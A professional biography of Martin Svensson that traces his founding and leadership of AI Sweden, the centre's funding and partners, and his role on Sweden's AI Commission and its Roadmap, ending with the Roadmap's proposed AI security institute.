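# Martin Svensson, former managing director of AI Sweden: a professional biography

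## Who Martin Svensson is, and the career before AI Sweden

Martin Svensson is an executive who helped found AI Sweden, Sweden's national centre for applied artificial intelligence, and headed it for almost seven years. Annika Elfström replaced him as acting managing director on 21 January 2026. He stayed on as senior advisor for what AI Sweden (2026) called a transition period, with no end date given. Linda Palmgren became managing director on 1 October 2026. Older interviews and podcast pages that introduce Svensson as the centre's head are out of date.

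### What AI Sweden does

The centre opened in Gothenburg on 6 February 2019 under the name AI Innovation of Sweden. Its purpose is to get Swedish organisations to use AI more, and sooner, to benefit society and make the country more competitive. It works through the companies, public bodies and universities that join it as partners and contribute to its work. By the time Svensson stepped down, it had more than 170 partners and about 100 staff.

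Veoneer, a maker of car-safety electronics, was one of the founding partners. According to Automotive Industries' *Veoneer partner in AI Innovation of Sweden* (2019), the company was using deep learning in the forward-looking cameras that help a car drive itself on a motorway, and it joined to develop reliable AI tools faster by working with others. The centre offered its partners shared resources, chiefly the "Data Factory", through which they can share data and, according to AI Sweden's current description, use computing power and storage for their own projects.

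"Applied" AI means putting existing methods to use in companies and public bodies, as distinct from basic research. In the Swedish Chamber's *Exclusive Interview with Martin Svensson, Managing Director, AI Sweden*, Svensson stressed that the centre works closely with the organisations that will use the technology. The distinction is not clean, because the centre's applied research team, which had about 30 people according to the same interview, develops language models as well as helping others to use them. The team's work is applied mostly because its problems come from the organisations that will use the results.

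LeakPro, a privacy tool developed in Sweden, is a good example. A model trained on people's medical or genetic records can sometimes reveal things about those people, which gives a hospital or research body a reason not to build it. LeakPro is meant to help find and manage such risks. AI Sweden signed a research partnership with Genomics England, a company owned by the British health department, under which the tool is to be tested in a large genomics research environment. The work involves research, but it addresses a problem that can keep a health service from using a system it might want to use.

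Much of the centre's other work involves no new technology. It runs the Health AI Academy Sweden with the country's seven university hospitals. The academy is to train 600 healthcare employees with 18 million kronor from the European Social Fund, or 30,000 kronor per person. In August 2025 the centre hired Stefan Ekberg, who had been responsible for introducing AI on a large scale at the forestry group Södra. His advice in AI Sweden's announcement (2025) was "to start with real business problems".

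In the Swedish Chamber interview, Svensson described the organisation as having three parts. The first was applied research. The second, and the fastest-growing, was AI adoption, which covers leadership and the skills an organisation needs before it can use the technology. The third brought partners together to collaborate and share what had worked.

### Funding, host and reporting lines

The state and the partners fund AI Sweden, with the state's money coming through Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency. Region Västra Götaland, the public authority for the part of western Sweden that includes Gothenburg, was also a funder at the opening, according to Akademiliv (2019), a University of Gothenburg news site. Vinnova was the main funder when just over 40 organisations had signed up, according to *Artificial intelligence initiative launched at Lindholmen Science Park*, a notice from IASP,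 the international association of science parks.

Vinnova's first grant to the centre was 30 million kronor for the three years from December 2018 to November 2021, according to the agency's project record, *AI Innovation of Sweden*. That is 10 million a year, a modest sum for a centre with a national remit, which helps explain why recruiting partners mattered so much from the start.

Lindholmen Science Park coordinated that grant. It is a Gothenburg organisation that brings companies, universities and public bodies together on joint projects, and it is also AI Sweden's official main host. AI Sweden has staff in six places around the country, and other organisations house some of them.

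When AI Sweden advertised for a permanent successor to Svensson, it specified that the new head would report both to the centre's steering committee and, as a member of Lindholmen Science Park's management team, to the science park's chief executive. The new head would have full responsibility for the staff and be expected to secure long-term funding. The job would also involve spending a good deal of time in Stockholm, close to decision makers.

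Those terms were for his successor, and Svensson's own may have differed in detail, but he probably had a double reporting line throughout. The launch statement of February 2019 listed his affiliation as Lindholmen Science Park, and when he stepped down in 2026, both AI Sweden's chairman, Peder Blomgren, and the science park's chief executive, Johan Löfvenholm, publicly thanked him.

### Swedish AI policy in 2018

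Work on the centre began the year the Swedish government was settling its first position on AI. The government had asked Vinnova to analyse how Swedish business and society could use the technology, with an interim report due in February 2018 and a final one by the end of April. In its English summary, Vinnova (2018) defined AI as "the ability of a machine to imitate intelligent human behaviour", which is broad enough to cover almost any business use. A conclusion directly relevant to the centre, as Vinnova (2019) later restated it, was that strong environments for collaboration were a key factor, both within Sweden and internationally.

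The government published its strategy, the *National Approach for Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2018. The European Commission's *Country report* on Sweden lists four priorities in it:

- education and training
- research
- innovation and use
- framework and infrastructure

The strategy was a statement of direction, meant as a reference for later initiatives. *A Comparison of AI Policies and Programmes* (Burden, Stenberg and colleagues, 2023) summarised its goal as making Sweden the best country in the world at applying AI. For a country of Sweden's size, aiming to lead in application was perhaps more realistic than aiming to lead in the underlying science. But the goal required somebody to help ordinary companies and public bodies apply AI.

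Research and education already had institutions responsible for them. The government enlisted six universities to develop AI courses and related work, with Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg as coordinator. The government's assignment, *Uppdrag om att etablera en kunskapsplattform för artificiell intelligens*, allowed each university to draw up to 500,000 kronor in 2018, or 3 million kronor in all. According to the University of Gothenburg, one of the six, the government's training initiative, AI Competence for Sweden, launched in June of that year.

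AI research had far more money than AI Innovation of Sweden. The Chalmers Foundation had committed 317 million kronor for 2019 to 2028 to a new AI centre at Chalmers, and contributions from industry might double that, according to *A new Chalmers centre for artificial intelligence* (2018), a note by a Chalmers researcher. The foundation's share alone comes to nearly 32 million kronor a year, slightly more than AI Innovation of Sweden's first grant from Vinnova provided over three years. The note also mentions WASP, a national research programme in AI and autonomous systems, and an "AI arena & data factory" planned for Lindholmen Science Park.

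That last item became AI Sweden. Vinnova's *Prestudy national AI Center* records a grant of 990,000 kronor to Lindholmen Science Park for planning work between July and November 2018. The work produced a plan for the centre's governance, services and budget, along with applications to Vinnova and Region Västra Götaland for basic funding.

The emphasis may have shifted before the opening. In August 2018, SAFER (2018), a vehicle-safety research centre that led the preliminary study of the data factory, described the aim as lifting Sweden to the world stage in AI research. By the opening, according to Akademiliv, the focus was on practical applications. SAFER is a research body and may have described the plan from its own perspective, but the practical focus matched the government's stated ambition more closely and left basic research to institutions with much larger budgets for it.

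### Education and earlier posts

The public profiles of Svensson do not give his education or the posts he held before 2018. The Swedish Chamber interview, HiQ's *The Nordics, AI, and the Future of Tech* and the notes to the AIAW Podcast's *Episode 090* all introduce him through his work at AI Sweden and mention no degree or earlier employer.

His documented career starts with the centre's opening. AI Sweden's launch statement, *AI Innovation of Sweden officially launched*, lists him as co-director. In remarks also carried by IASP, he mentioned the "hundreds of discussions we have had" during the preparatory work. This suggests he was involved in the planning in 2018, but it does not show when he joined Lindholmen Science Park or where he came from.

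Martin Svensson is a common name in Sweden, and two other entries under it could easily be mistaken for his. Zonebourse, a French financial-data site, lists a Martin Svensson as head of transport and environmental technology at Vinnova. No second source connects this man with the former managing director of AI Sweden, so the post does not belong in his biography. The entry has no dates, does not mention AI Sweden, and classes Vinnova, a state agency, as a private financial conglomerate. The post could be mistaken for an early job of his because Vinnova later funded AI Sweden and Lindholmen's region is a centre of the car industry.

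The other is a lecturer at Blekinge Institute of Technology (BTH) in southern Sweden, and nothing but the name links him to the subject of this biography. His BTH staff page, *Martin Svensson*, lists courses in management, research methods and business strategy, and a project on local entrepreneurship and crime starting in 2024, when his namesake was running AI Sweden.

The government's AI Commission, appointed in December 2023 to propose AI policy, listed one member only as "Director Martin Svensson". AI Sweden's *Swedish Government establishes new AI commission* (2023) confirms that he was AI Sweden's managing director.

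## Founding, running and handing over AI Sweden

Svensson was one of several founders of AI Sweden, but the idea was probably not his. In Computer Weekly's *AI Sweden connects the dots to keep the country competitive*, Mikael Ljungblom dated the idea to 2017, when he was a political adviser to Sweden's minister for digital development and saw that Japan and China were investing in AI. He found an ally in Mats Nordlund, who worked in Gothenburg's car industry. Johanna Bergman of Lindholmen Science Park joined them in 2018 and worked on the feasibility study. Ljungblom and Bergman's account does not mention Svensson.

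Svensson's account starts in May 2018. In AI Sweden's *Time for action* (2019), an interview from two weeks after the opening, he said of that month, "I don't think we fully understood what we got ourselves into". So he was already working on the centre before Vinnova's planning grant began in July.

### Setting up

The founders decided early to hold as many one-to-one meetings with organisations as they could, mainly to find out what companies and public bodies needed. Bergman described similarly wide talks that included municipalities, regions, universities and a few foreign organisations. This was slow work, but membership was voluntary and the centre had little money to attract members.

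Svensson said the greatest challenge was partly that hundreds of organisations were interested, and partly the need to "conceptualise enough for people to understand and yet be allowed to influence". A company can hardly join an undefined project, but it has less reason to join if others have already decided everything.

By the time the centre opened, its founders had decided on the shared facilities, chiefly the Data Factory and an office where partners' staff could work side by side. They left the choice of projects more open and invited ideas from partners. Svensson said the centre would favour projects that made existing data available, mattered to many organisations or sped up AI research and innovation.

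More than 40 organisations had joined by then. Svensson expected others to follow in the spring, but wanted to produce something useful for the existing partners first. He also wanted each task to go to the organisation in Sweden best suited to it, which would make the centre more of a coordinator than a laboratory.

A few months later, on 29 May 2019, the centre's first Founders Forum elected a steering committee for one year, according to AI Sweden's *Steering board established for AI Innovation of Sweden* (2019). Five of the seats went to appointees. The two public funders, Vinnova and Region Västra Götaland, had one each, two were for the branches planned in Stockholm and in Skåne, Sweden's southernmost region, and Svensson had the fifth.

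### Two directors, then one

Svensson shared the top job for more than half of his seven years in charge. Daniel Gillblad, head of AI research at the state-owned research institute RISE, became part-time co-director for scientific vision on 1 September 2019. Svensson, who had been a co-director since the launch, was responsible for operations, according to AI Sweden's *AI Innovation of Sweden strengthens the management team with Daniel Gillblad* (2019).

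Gillblad had worked in AI research since 1999 and gave the centre scientific standing. He left RISE in December 2020 to become co-director for research and strategy, as AI Sweden (2020) announced. In September 2021 he also became director of the Chalmers AI Research Center, according to AI Sweden's *Daniel Gillblad will help bridge the gap between AI application and research* (2021).

Job titles are the best public evidence of who did what. Gillblad had another job for much of the period, so daily management probably fell mostly to Svensson. But Gillblad's title included strategy from 2020, so it would be wrong to credit Svensson alone with the centre's direction in those years.

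The centre also changed its name from AI Innovation of Sweden to AI Sweden sometime between 4 September 2019 and 4 December 2020.

Svensson most likely became sole managing director between mid-August and December 2023. About three years after the opening, *AI Sweden heading for an AI transformed Sweden*, an article from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), still described him as "operational co-director". Gillblad was still co-director on 16 August 2023, according to a notice from Malta's digital innovation authority (MDIA) about a Swedish AI prize. By December, when the government put Svensson on its AI Commission, AI Sweden was calling him managing director, and he signed its *Impact report 2023* with that title.

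It is also unclear why the centre gave up the shared leadership. Gillblad still took part in its work. AI Sweden's *Impact report 2024* has a picture of him on stage with the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at one of the centre's events in December 2024.

### From shared technologies to sectors

At first the centre organised much of its work around technologies that many industries could use. One was edge learning, in which each site, such as a car or a hospital, trains a model on its own data and sends only the model to a central point, which combines it with the others. AI Sweden opened a laboratory for this in Gothenburg on 27 April 2022 with Volvo Cars, Ericsson, the computer maker HPE and Zenseact, a developer of driving software.

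AI Sweden also worked on language technology. Computer Weekly reported that the centre took up Swedish because global technology companies were not interested in such a small language. This work led to GPT-SW3, a large language model for the Nordic languages, which the centre released openly in November 2023.

The case for this work has since changed. In AI Sweden's *Impact report 2025*, Nina Ökvist, who heads its language team, accepted that commercial models are sometimes good enough but argued that many public uses need open models whose workings people can inspect. The team now works on OpenEuroLLM, a project of 20 European organisations with a budget of 34 million euros.

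Working across industries led organisations to use models and data from unexpected fields. Some hospitals used models from self-driving cars to predict how the hospital would function, and car companies used a dataset on the behaviour of Baltic seabirds as a stand-in for driving data. Such exchanges are hard to plan, and they are a fair argument for putting very different organisations in one partnership.

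By late 2024, Svensson wanted more work aimed at particular sectors. "We're diving deeper into sectors like healthcare, municipalities, and energy," he told the Swedish Chamber. He also hoped to start putting a value, by 2025, on AI systems that benefit society but that no single organisation could build.

AI Sweden was already running a sector programme when Svensson first described sectors as the main direction in 2024. The programme, for municipalities and civil society, started in 2022. It funded 33 development projects and set up an AI council for municipalities before it closed in May 2026, according to AI Sweden's *'Collaboration for AI in Municipalities and Civil Society'* (2026). The centre's current list of initiatives also includes the car industry and a digital assistant for the public sector, according to AI Sweden's *Sector initiatives and applied AI projects*.

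That assistant, Svea, is the clearest example of organisations building a system together. Three municipalities, three regions and the chip maker Intel worked with AI Sweden on a prototype in 2024. A year later, 55 public bodies were taking part and sharing the cost, and more than 65 others were due to join in 2026. Svea offers a chat interface that runs on computers in Sweden, and the project also covers training, legal questions and secure data sharing.

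AI Sweden estimates that Svea saves time worth 50 million kronor a year. The estimate is based on users' own reports, which average about 1.9 hours saved a week per active user. AI Sweden also reports more than 15,000 registered users, but they cannot all be active. If they were, over 45 working weeks a year, an hour of their time would be worth about 39 kronor, far below a Swedish wage. Active users are therefore probably a small share of the total, and their number would be a better measure of Svea's success than the number of registrations.

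The other two branches that Svensson described, adoption and collaboration between partners, are harder to judge because they mostly produce training and contacts. Since 2021, according to AI Sweden's *News*, the centre has measured how ready its partners are to use AI with a method it adapted from a German organisation. In 2024 more than 400 executives took its courses. That autumn it arranged 62 one-to-one meetings between partners in three cities, much as the founders had done for themselves in 2018.

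### The Nordic-Baltic centre

The plan for a Nordic-Baltic AI centre, which Svensson mentioned in the same interview, led to a new organisation. All Things Nordic's *Preparations for a Nordic AI Center are underway* (2024) reported that Nordic Innovation, an agency under the Nordic Council of Ministers, had asked AI Sweden to draw up a proposal with AI Finland and the Norwegian industry body IKT-Norge.

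In January 2025 the Council of Ministers announced that it planned to contribute 5 million Danish kroner a year to the centre for three years. By June the grant had doubled to a total of 30 million. The centre, New Nordics AI, opened in Helsinki on 22 October 2025, with its secretariat in Stockholm.

Ljungblom, who had pushed for a Swedish centre in 2017, became one of two interim heads of New Nordics AI, alongside Iida Lähdemäki of AI Finland. Their job was to set up the organisation, find more money and start the first projects, according to AI Sweden's *Mikael Ljungblom appointed interim Managing Director for New Nordics AI* (2025). The five organisations behind the centre came from Sweden, Finland, Denmark, Norway and Iceland. Despite the centre's name, Baltic members were still only an ambition two months before it opened.

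According to Vinnova's *AI Sweden*, AI Sweden listed the new centre among the main results of an 18-month project to which Vinnova had given 2 million kronor. It is fair to count the centre as a result for Svensson's organisation, but his personal part in it is harder to establish, because Ljungblom was AI Sweden's director of international relations and the more visible figure.

### Partners, staff and money

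AI Sweden's growth under Svensson is well documented, though nearly all the figures come from the centre itself. The latest partner count, in AI Sweden's *National center for applied AI*, dates from after he stepped down.

| Date | Partners | Staff | Money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | More than 40 | No figure | 30 million kronor from Vinnova over three years | AI Sweden; Vinnova |
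| December 2020 | Close to 100 | No figure | No figure | AI Sweden |
| About 2022 | 120 | No figure | No figure | NTNU |
| End of 2024 | More than 140 | About 30 in applied research alone | About 300 million kronor in 2024, including contributions in kind | AI Sweden; Swedish Chamber |
| January 2026 | More than 170 | More than 100 | 143 million kronor in 2025, plus an estimated 200 million or more in kind | AI Sweden; AI Sweden |
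| Autumn 2026 | More than 180 | No figure | No figure | AI Sweden |

The number of partner organisations more than quadrupled in seven years, with the fastest growth early on, when it more than doubled in under two years. Organisations contribute to the centre when they join, so this growth is evidence that they valued it.

AI Sweden reported partner growth of 30 per cent in 2025, but it had already reported more than 150 partners at the start of that year, and an increase from 150 to 170 is about 13 per cent. The 30 per cent may count new partners without subtracting those that left. Some partners also seem to have left in 2024. Vinnova's *Increasing Partner value* gives a total of just over 120 partners in 2023, and 41 joined in 2024, but the total at the end of that year was only a little above 140.

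Investment in 2024 was 300 million kronor, including partners' time and other contributions in kind. The 2025 figure of 143 million excludes such contributions, and adding their estimated value gives a comparable total of at least 343 million. The 300 and 343 million totals depend on how AI Sweden values contributions such as partners' time and loaned computers, so the 143 million figure is more certain.

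Burden and colleagues put Vinnova's comparatively modest share at about 150 million kronor from 2018 to the end of 2024, or roughly 25 million a year. The money covered the centre's basic costs and particular projects, such as those on language and edge learning. Region Västra Götaland added 7 million a year for the Gothenburg office.

These figures do not show whether Swedish organisations use AI better because of the centre. In AI Sweden's partner survey for 2024, 86 per cent of respondents said they had become more ready to use AI. But the survey had no comparison group, and interest in AI was rising almost everywhere that year, so many organisations outside the partnership might have given the same answer.

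Some claims about individual projects have a similar problem. In its 2025 report, AI Sweden cites a projected cut of up to 88 per cent in carbon dioxide emissions from certain processes at Volvo Group's plant in Skövde. Most of that cut would come from replacing fossil-fuelled furnaces with electric ones. The AI system is meant to keep the plant from drawing heavily on the grid when the surrounding town also needs electricity, which may well make the switch easier.

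The most useful outside judgement is an evaluation by the consultancy Ramboll, with a researcher from Halmstad University, for Vinnova. It covers AI Sweden's work up to the end of 2024, and Svensson was co-director or managing director for that whole period. Vinnova helped start the centre and has been its largest single funder, so the evaluation is not fully independent, but its findings are mixed enough to be credible.

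Vinnova's *Evaluation by AI Sweden, 2019-2024* found that the centre had a strong position and that others saw it as a legitimate, unifying organisation. The centre had led to new collaborations, and larger companies and public bodies benefited most from its expertise and networks. But the partners' needs were so different that it was hard to offer something clearly useful to all of them. The centre's broad scope and complicated funding also made it less clear how its activities led to results at the partner organisations.

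The first of these criticisms resembles the difficulty Svensson had named in 2019. He built the partnership by welcoming almost every kind of organisation, which made it large and gave it legitimacy. But it also meant that a car maker, a small municipality and a start-up all expected something from the same hundred people. The sector work was a reasonable response, but it became the main direction too late for the evaluation to show whether it helped.

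The funding is complicated because of how the centre was set up. In 2023, Burden and colleagues described AI Sweden as formally a research project, coordinated by Lindholmen Science Park, that itself coordinated about 30 other projects. They recommended that Sweden look into long-term funding for strategic AI initiatives. Håkan Burden and Susanne Stenberg, who were responsible for the parts about Sweden, work at RISE, a founding partner of AI Sweden, and said they were not neutral.

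AI Sweden does not seem to have responded publicly to the evaluation, which Vinnova published in March 2026. The following month, AI Sweden advertised for Svensson's permanent successor, asking for "measurable results", more precision and new sources of income. The centre was looking for someone to work on the same weaknesses the evaluation had identified, though the evaluation may not have prompted the advertisement's wording.

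### Handing over

Two months before he stepped down, Svensson won the leadership category of Årets Samhällsaktör, or "Societal Actor of the Year". The business newspaper Dagens industri and the communications consultancy Gullers Grupp give the award to people and organisations that put the public good first. According to AI Sweden (2025), the jury praised his inclusive and generous leadership and wrote that "when politicians have hesitated, Martin Svensson has taken responsibility".

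Svensson said the award recognised the whole centre's work. The award is good evidence of his standing in Swedish business but weaker evidence of what the centre achieved, because the jury named no particular project or result in its citation.

AI Sweden announced Svensson's departure as managing director on 21 January 2026. It presented the change as his own decision and as "a natural step into the next phase" for an organisation entering its eighth year. Svensson said only that it was time to hand over the responsibility. The announcement contains no hint of a dispute or a new job.

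Less than five months earlier, AI Sweden had announced the appointment of Annika Elfström, the acting head, to the new post of operations and impact director. Before that she was chief digital officer at the fashion chain Lindex, where she helped launch one of the first trials of generative AI in Swedish retail. When AI Sweden hired her, Svensson said her experience of digital change in large organisations was "exactly what is needed" (AI Sweden, 2025).

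The search for a permanent head took until late summer. The advertisement went up on 27 April 2026, according to the job board Ledigajobb.se (2026), and applications closed on 19 May. AI Sweden wanted somebody with long experience of leading and expanding private-sector organisations. Svensson's task in 2018 was different, because there was no organisation to expand and he mainly had to persuade others to join.

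Linda Palmgren fits that description. When AI Sweden announced her appointment on 27 August, she was a board member and an adviser on AI and business transformation, and had been a chief executive for many years. She took over on 1 October from Elfström, who had led the centre for just over eight months. Elfström stayed on, and AI Sweden's *Our team* lists them both.

Svensson's last recorded role is a temporary post as senior advisor to AI Sweden from January 2026. Palmgren's arrival may have ended it, so it is unclear whether Svensson still advises the organisation.

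## The AI Commission and Svensson's views on Swedish AI policy

While running AI Sweden, Svensson sat on the government's AI Commission. The government set it up on 7 December 2023 to propose measures to strengthen the safe and sustainable development and use of AI in Sweden. It appointed Carl-Henric Svanberg, a former chairman of Volvo, as chair, and named Svensson and nine others as members the same day. They included a professor, an information-security specialist and an editor-in-chief.

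The government had asked the AI Commission (AI-kommissionen in Swedish) for a report by 1 July 2025. The AI Commission (2024) delivered its *Roadmap for Sweden* early, on 26 November 2024, because it thought important political decisions were urgent. At the press conference, it said more bluntly that AI was moving fast, Sweden was behind, and delay was dangerous. By then the members had held 28 internal meetings and more than 200 with outside organisations and experts. The commission later issued a supplementary version, SOU 2025:12, to meet the formal rules on committee reports and impact assessments.

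Svensson defended the early date of the AI Commission's final report. In AI Sweden's *The Swedish Government's AI Commission submits its final report* (2024), he said the date underlined one of the report's main messages, that "Sweden must take urgent action". He called the report an important first step but said Sweden still had to make large investments in several sectors.

### What the Roadmap proposed

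In *AI Commission raises the bar for government* (2024), the industry body TechSverige said the Roadmap has 75 proposals and urged the government to adopt it as its strategy. The Commission put the cost at 2.76 billion kronor in the first year and 16.7 billion over ten years.

| Area | Cost over ten years (million kronor) |
|---|---|
| Cutting-edge research | 6,550 |
| Public sector | 2,265 |
| Skills | 2,197 |
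| International positions | 2,180 |
| Computing power | 1,755 |
| Security | 850 |
| Innovation | 580 |
| Leadership and governance | 175 |
| Inquiries | 120 |
| Data | 40 |
| Total | 16,712 |

The Commission thought the root problem was weak central leadership. It wanted a task force at the Prime Minister's Office, chaired by a state secretary, to prepare a national AI strategy by spring 2025 and then check that ministries carried it out. After five years the government would decide whether it still needed the task force. Leadership and governance account for only about 1 per cent of the total cost.

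Research would get almost 40 per cent. The largest item was a small number of centres of excellence, at 300 million kronor a year for ten years. For the public sector, the Commission proposed an "AI workshop", a shared infrastructure on which state agencies, regions and municipalities could develop AI services and use each other's. The Swedish Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency would provide the workshop, and small municipalities could ask its experts for help. AI Sweden was already working on a similar problem through Svea, its shared assistant for public bodies.

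Some of the Commission's cheaper proposals were at least as far-reaching as the more expensive ones. The Commission wanted to reverse the main rule in Sweden's secrecy law, so that public authorities could normally exchange information about individuals. It also wanted everyone to have free access to AI tools that had passed a quality check, and compared this to Sweden's home PC reform of 1998.

All these sums are gross costs. The Commission was convinced that higher productivity would bring large savings and revenues, but it gave no overall estimate because it found none reliable enough. The Roadmap therefore argues for the spending without showing that the benefits would exceed the cost.

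Svensson signed the Roadmap with the chair and the other members. The Roadmap does not record who argued for which proposal, so no proposal can be credited to him alone. Evidence of his views has to come from what he said under his own name.

### Putting AI to use

Svensson's central argument is that Sweden has most to gain from applying AI. He said in a June 2025 statement that the technology has a real effect only once people use it (AI Sweden, 2025).

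Svensson's organisation had set out the reasoning more fully on 31 October 2023, before the Commission existed. AI Sweden (2023) told the government that powerful AI was already free or available as a service, so the bottleneck was often leadership and the ability to use it. It asked for a billion kronor for applied AI, to be paid out through Vinnova, and wanted applied research to have much higher priority relative to basic research. Svensson did not sign the document, though he was head or co-head of AI Sweden at the time. The argument also suited AI Sweden's interests, since it was a centre for applied AI and depended on Vinnova's money.

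The Commission likewise held that most of AI's value comes from using it. But the tools people use are mostly American. Stefan Wendin, a Swedish AI commentator, warned in Realtid's *Varningen* (2026) that Sweden has the talent but may lose the profits when companies abroad commercialise the technology. He wants a new strategy to make Sweden less dependent on the American technology giants. This is a good objection to relying on application alone, but it concerns how much of the gain stays in Sweden, and a Swedish hospital can still save staff time by using an American model.

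In 2023 AI Sweden cited a government agency's finding that companies using AI were 7 per cent more productive than others in 2019 and 2020. This is weak evidence that AI raised productivity, since well-run companies may adopt new technology sooner. *Forskaren* (Gullström, 2026), an article in the business paper Dagens PS, reported that Swedish companies use AI more than almost any others in the EU, but that no effect on productivity is measurable yet. Its headline quotes a researcher's explanation that companies sprinkle a little AI over the business and hope that something will happen.

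Svensson could reasonably attribute this finding to poor leadership, but it still makes the spread of AI a poor measure of success. The trade union SRAT had made a related complaint about the Roadmap in *Remissvar AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (May 2025), saying that the Commission concentrated too much on catching up and had not analysed what the overall purpose of AI should be. The question of purpose also applies to any call for faster adoption.

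### Leadership and the Global AI Index

Svensson thinks leadership holds Sweden back more than technology does. In late 2024 he told the Swedish Chamber that AI was ready to use, and that success now depended on leaders who would experiment and adapt quickly. He said Swedish leadership culture had worked very well for decades but was "perhaps not perfectly ideal for the new era".

In the same interview he pointed to Sweden's fall in the Global AI Index, from 17th place in 2023 to 25th in 2024. Tortoise Media, a British news organisation, compiles the index, which compares 83 countries on how far AI has developed in society as a whole. Sweden came tenth among EU members in 2024, behind Finland and Denmark. There seems to be no later ranking for Sweden.

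The index supports part of Svensson's case. Sweden ranked 57th on government strategy, one of the index's dimensions, and the Commission called this a crucial weakness. SKR, the association of Swedish municipalities and regions, agreed that the lack of leadership was a central weakness. Its members run much of the welfare system and deal with the consequences, but they would also benefit from more state help.

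The index is a fair argument for a national strategy, but Svensson was also talking about managers, and a low score for government strategy does not show that Swedish management culture is the problem. The high rate of AI use that Gullström reported for companies is evidence against that, at least on adoption. A ranking is also relative, so Sweden could have improved between 2023 and 2024 and still fallen because other countries improved faster.

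### Regulation

Svensson told the Swedish Chamber, "We need regulation, but the question is what regulation and how." He was speaking about the EU AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and sets strict rules for other, high-risk uses. He worried that too much regulation would hold back smaller organisations in particular, and noted that some global technology companies had already delayed launching services in Europe.

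He also warned that the effects could be harmful if Sweden over-interpreted the EU's AI Act "like we did with GDPR", the EU's data protection law. He hoped AI Sweden could help the Nordic countries interpret the AI Act consistently with one another.

The Commission described much the same problem. It found that uncertainty about the GDPR leads decision-makers in companies and public bodies to reject possible AI systems rather than risk breaking the rules. Svensson was a member, so the finding is not independent support for his view, but the Commission had consulted widely and its account is plausible.

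His other evidence fits the warning less well. The way Swedish lawyers read the rules can hardly explain why an American company would hold back a product from the whole EU. Swedish law itself also creates some obstacles. The Commission's example is precision medicine, in which doctors compare a patient's genes and other markers with those of other patients. Swedish law on patient data does not expressly allow staff to look at one patient's records to treat another, and a bolder reading of the GDPR would not change that.

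One argument for caution is that the rules protect people whose data others want to use. Svensson said that Sweden had to "find a balance". He gave no example of a GDPR decision that went too far, so it is hard to tell what balance he wanted.

### AI Sweden's response to the Roadmap

The government invited comments on the Roadmap in 2025, as it normally does with committee reports. Many respondents shared the Roadmap's ambition but wanted changes. The Young Academy of Sweden, which represents younger researchers, responded with "critical objections and recommendations".

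In its reply of 3 June, AI Sweden welcomed the Roadmap and agreed that Sweden had to act quickly, but asked for clearer priorities and more targeted initiatives. Svensson and seven colleagues signed the response, *Remissvar för SOU 2022:12 AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2025). It does not mention that he had signed the Roadmap itself about six months earlier, so AI Sweden's praise is not an independent endorsement. The changes AI Sweden asked for are more informative, though they are also joint positions.

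AI Sweden differed most clearly from the Commission on the task force. The Commission had proposed reviewing it after five years, while AI Sweden wanted a permanent body with expert staff, its own budget and a direct link to a group of state secretaries. AI Sweden argued that a new strategy would not be enough without a funded action plan and somebody with the power to coordinate ministries.

AI Sweden also wanted to adjust the research proposals. It supported the centres of excellence but asked the government to add environments led by practical needs, where companies, public bodies and universities would work together. Such environments would closely resemble AI Sweden, which elsewhere in the response named itself as a platform the state should use to spread AI. AI Sweden therefore had an obvious interest in the proposal, though the proposal may still be sound.

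The centre asked for long-term funding for the AI workshop and for the government to build on existing collaborations. The Roadmap's figures help explain the concern about funding. Its public-sector proposals cost 512 million kronor a year from the second year to the fifth, but only 60 million in total over the next five years. The Commission intended the workshop to charge its users, which may explain part of the drop.

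AI Sweden's most concrete complaint was that unclear copyright rules meant nobody in Sweden could train a generative model on Swedish web pages without risking legal action. As a result, it wrote, Swedish organisations had to depend on foreign models, sometimes trained on data of unknown origin. The centre, which had practical experience from building GPT-SW3, asked the government to give someone clear responsibility and funding for Swedish models.

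### Sweden's AI Strategy

The government presented its strategy on 20 February 2026, about a year later than the Commission had wanted. The main goal of *Sweden's AI Strategy* (Government Offices of Sweden, 2026) is for Sweden to rank among the world's top ten AI nations. On the Global AI Index, Sweden would have to climb at least 15 places from its 2024 position. The government also wants Sweden to lead the world in using AI in public administration.

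The strategy builds on the Roadmap, and many of the measures predate the strategy. According to the Government Offices of Sweden's *Action plan for Sweden's AI Strategy*, the government adopted most of them in 2025. The table compares AI Sweden's main requests with what the government did or planned.

| AI Sweden's request, June 2025 | Government measure |
|---|---|
| A permanent task force at the Prime Minister's Office | An AI secretariat at the Ministry of Finance |
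| An action plan that can be followed up | An action plan and yearly follow-up |
| An AI workshop with long-term funding | Money for the two agencies; work starts in 2026, with full operation by 2030 |
| A legal test environment for public and private bodies | More money for the privacy authority's test environment, mainly to help public administration |
| Clear responsibility and funding for Swedish language models | More money for the National Library, which is to prepare wider public use of its models and examine copyright |
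| Easier data sharing | A planned bill on making public bodies' data systems work together, and a new guidance service |

*Sweden's AI Strategy in five minutes*, from the Swedish Ministry of Finance, describes the yearly follow-up, and *Under construction*, a September 2025 commentary from TechSverige, describes the secretariat. AI Sweden got much of what it asked for on the workshop and the action plan, but not the central body it considered most important. The government has also acted on Svensson's worry about over-interpretation by setting up a council to help ensure that Sweden does not go beyond the minimum when it turns EU legislation into national rules. The council may stop legislators from adding requirements, but the privacy authority's test environment is more likely to help a municipal lawyer who is unsure what the existing ones mean.

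TechSverige was less enthusiastic than AI Sweden about the workshop. It feared that the two agencies would compete with private suppliers, and that other public bodies would put off their own AI projects while they waited for the workshop, which was not planned to be fully operational until 2030.

Mikael Ljungblom, AI Sweden's policy director, gave the organisation's public comment on the strategy a month after Svensson had stepped down. He welcomed the goals but said that the measures so far "will not be enough to get us there" (AI Sweden, 2026). He again asked for a permanent central function in the Government Offices, continuing the position that Svensson signed in 2025. The article does not quote Svensson.

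### Safety and loss of control

The Roadmap treats AI risk mainly as a matter of national and technical security. It covers cyberattacks, disinformation, autonomous weapons and dependence on systems that may fail. The Commission proposed an independent AI security institute with 30 million kronor a year and a research fund of 50 million. It also proposed another 50 million a year for research on AI and cybersecurity at Cybercampus Sweden, a national centre in Stockholm. Together these make up the Roadmap's entire security budget of 850 million kronor, about 5 per cent of the total.

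The institute would study the risks of AI, publish a yearly report and work with similar institutes abroad. It would also have a clear remit to say when a risk was imaginary or exaggerated.

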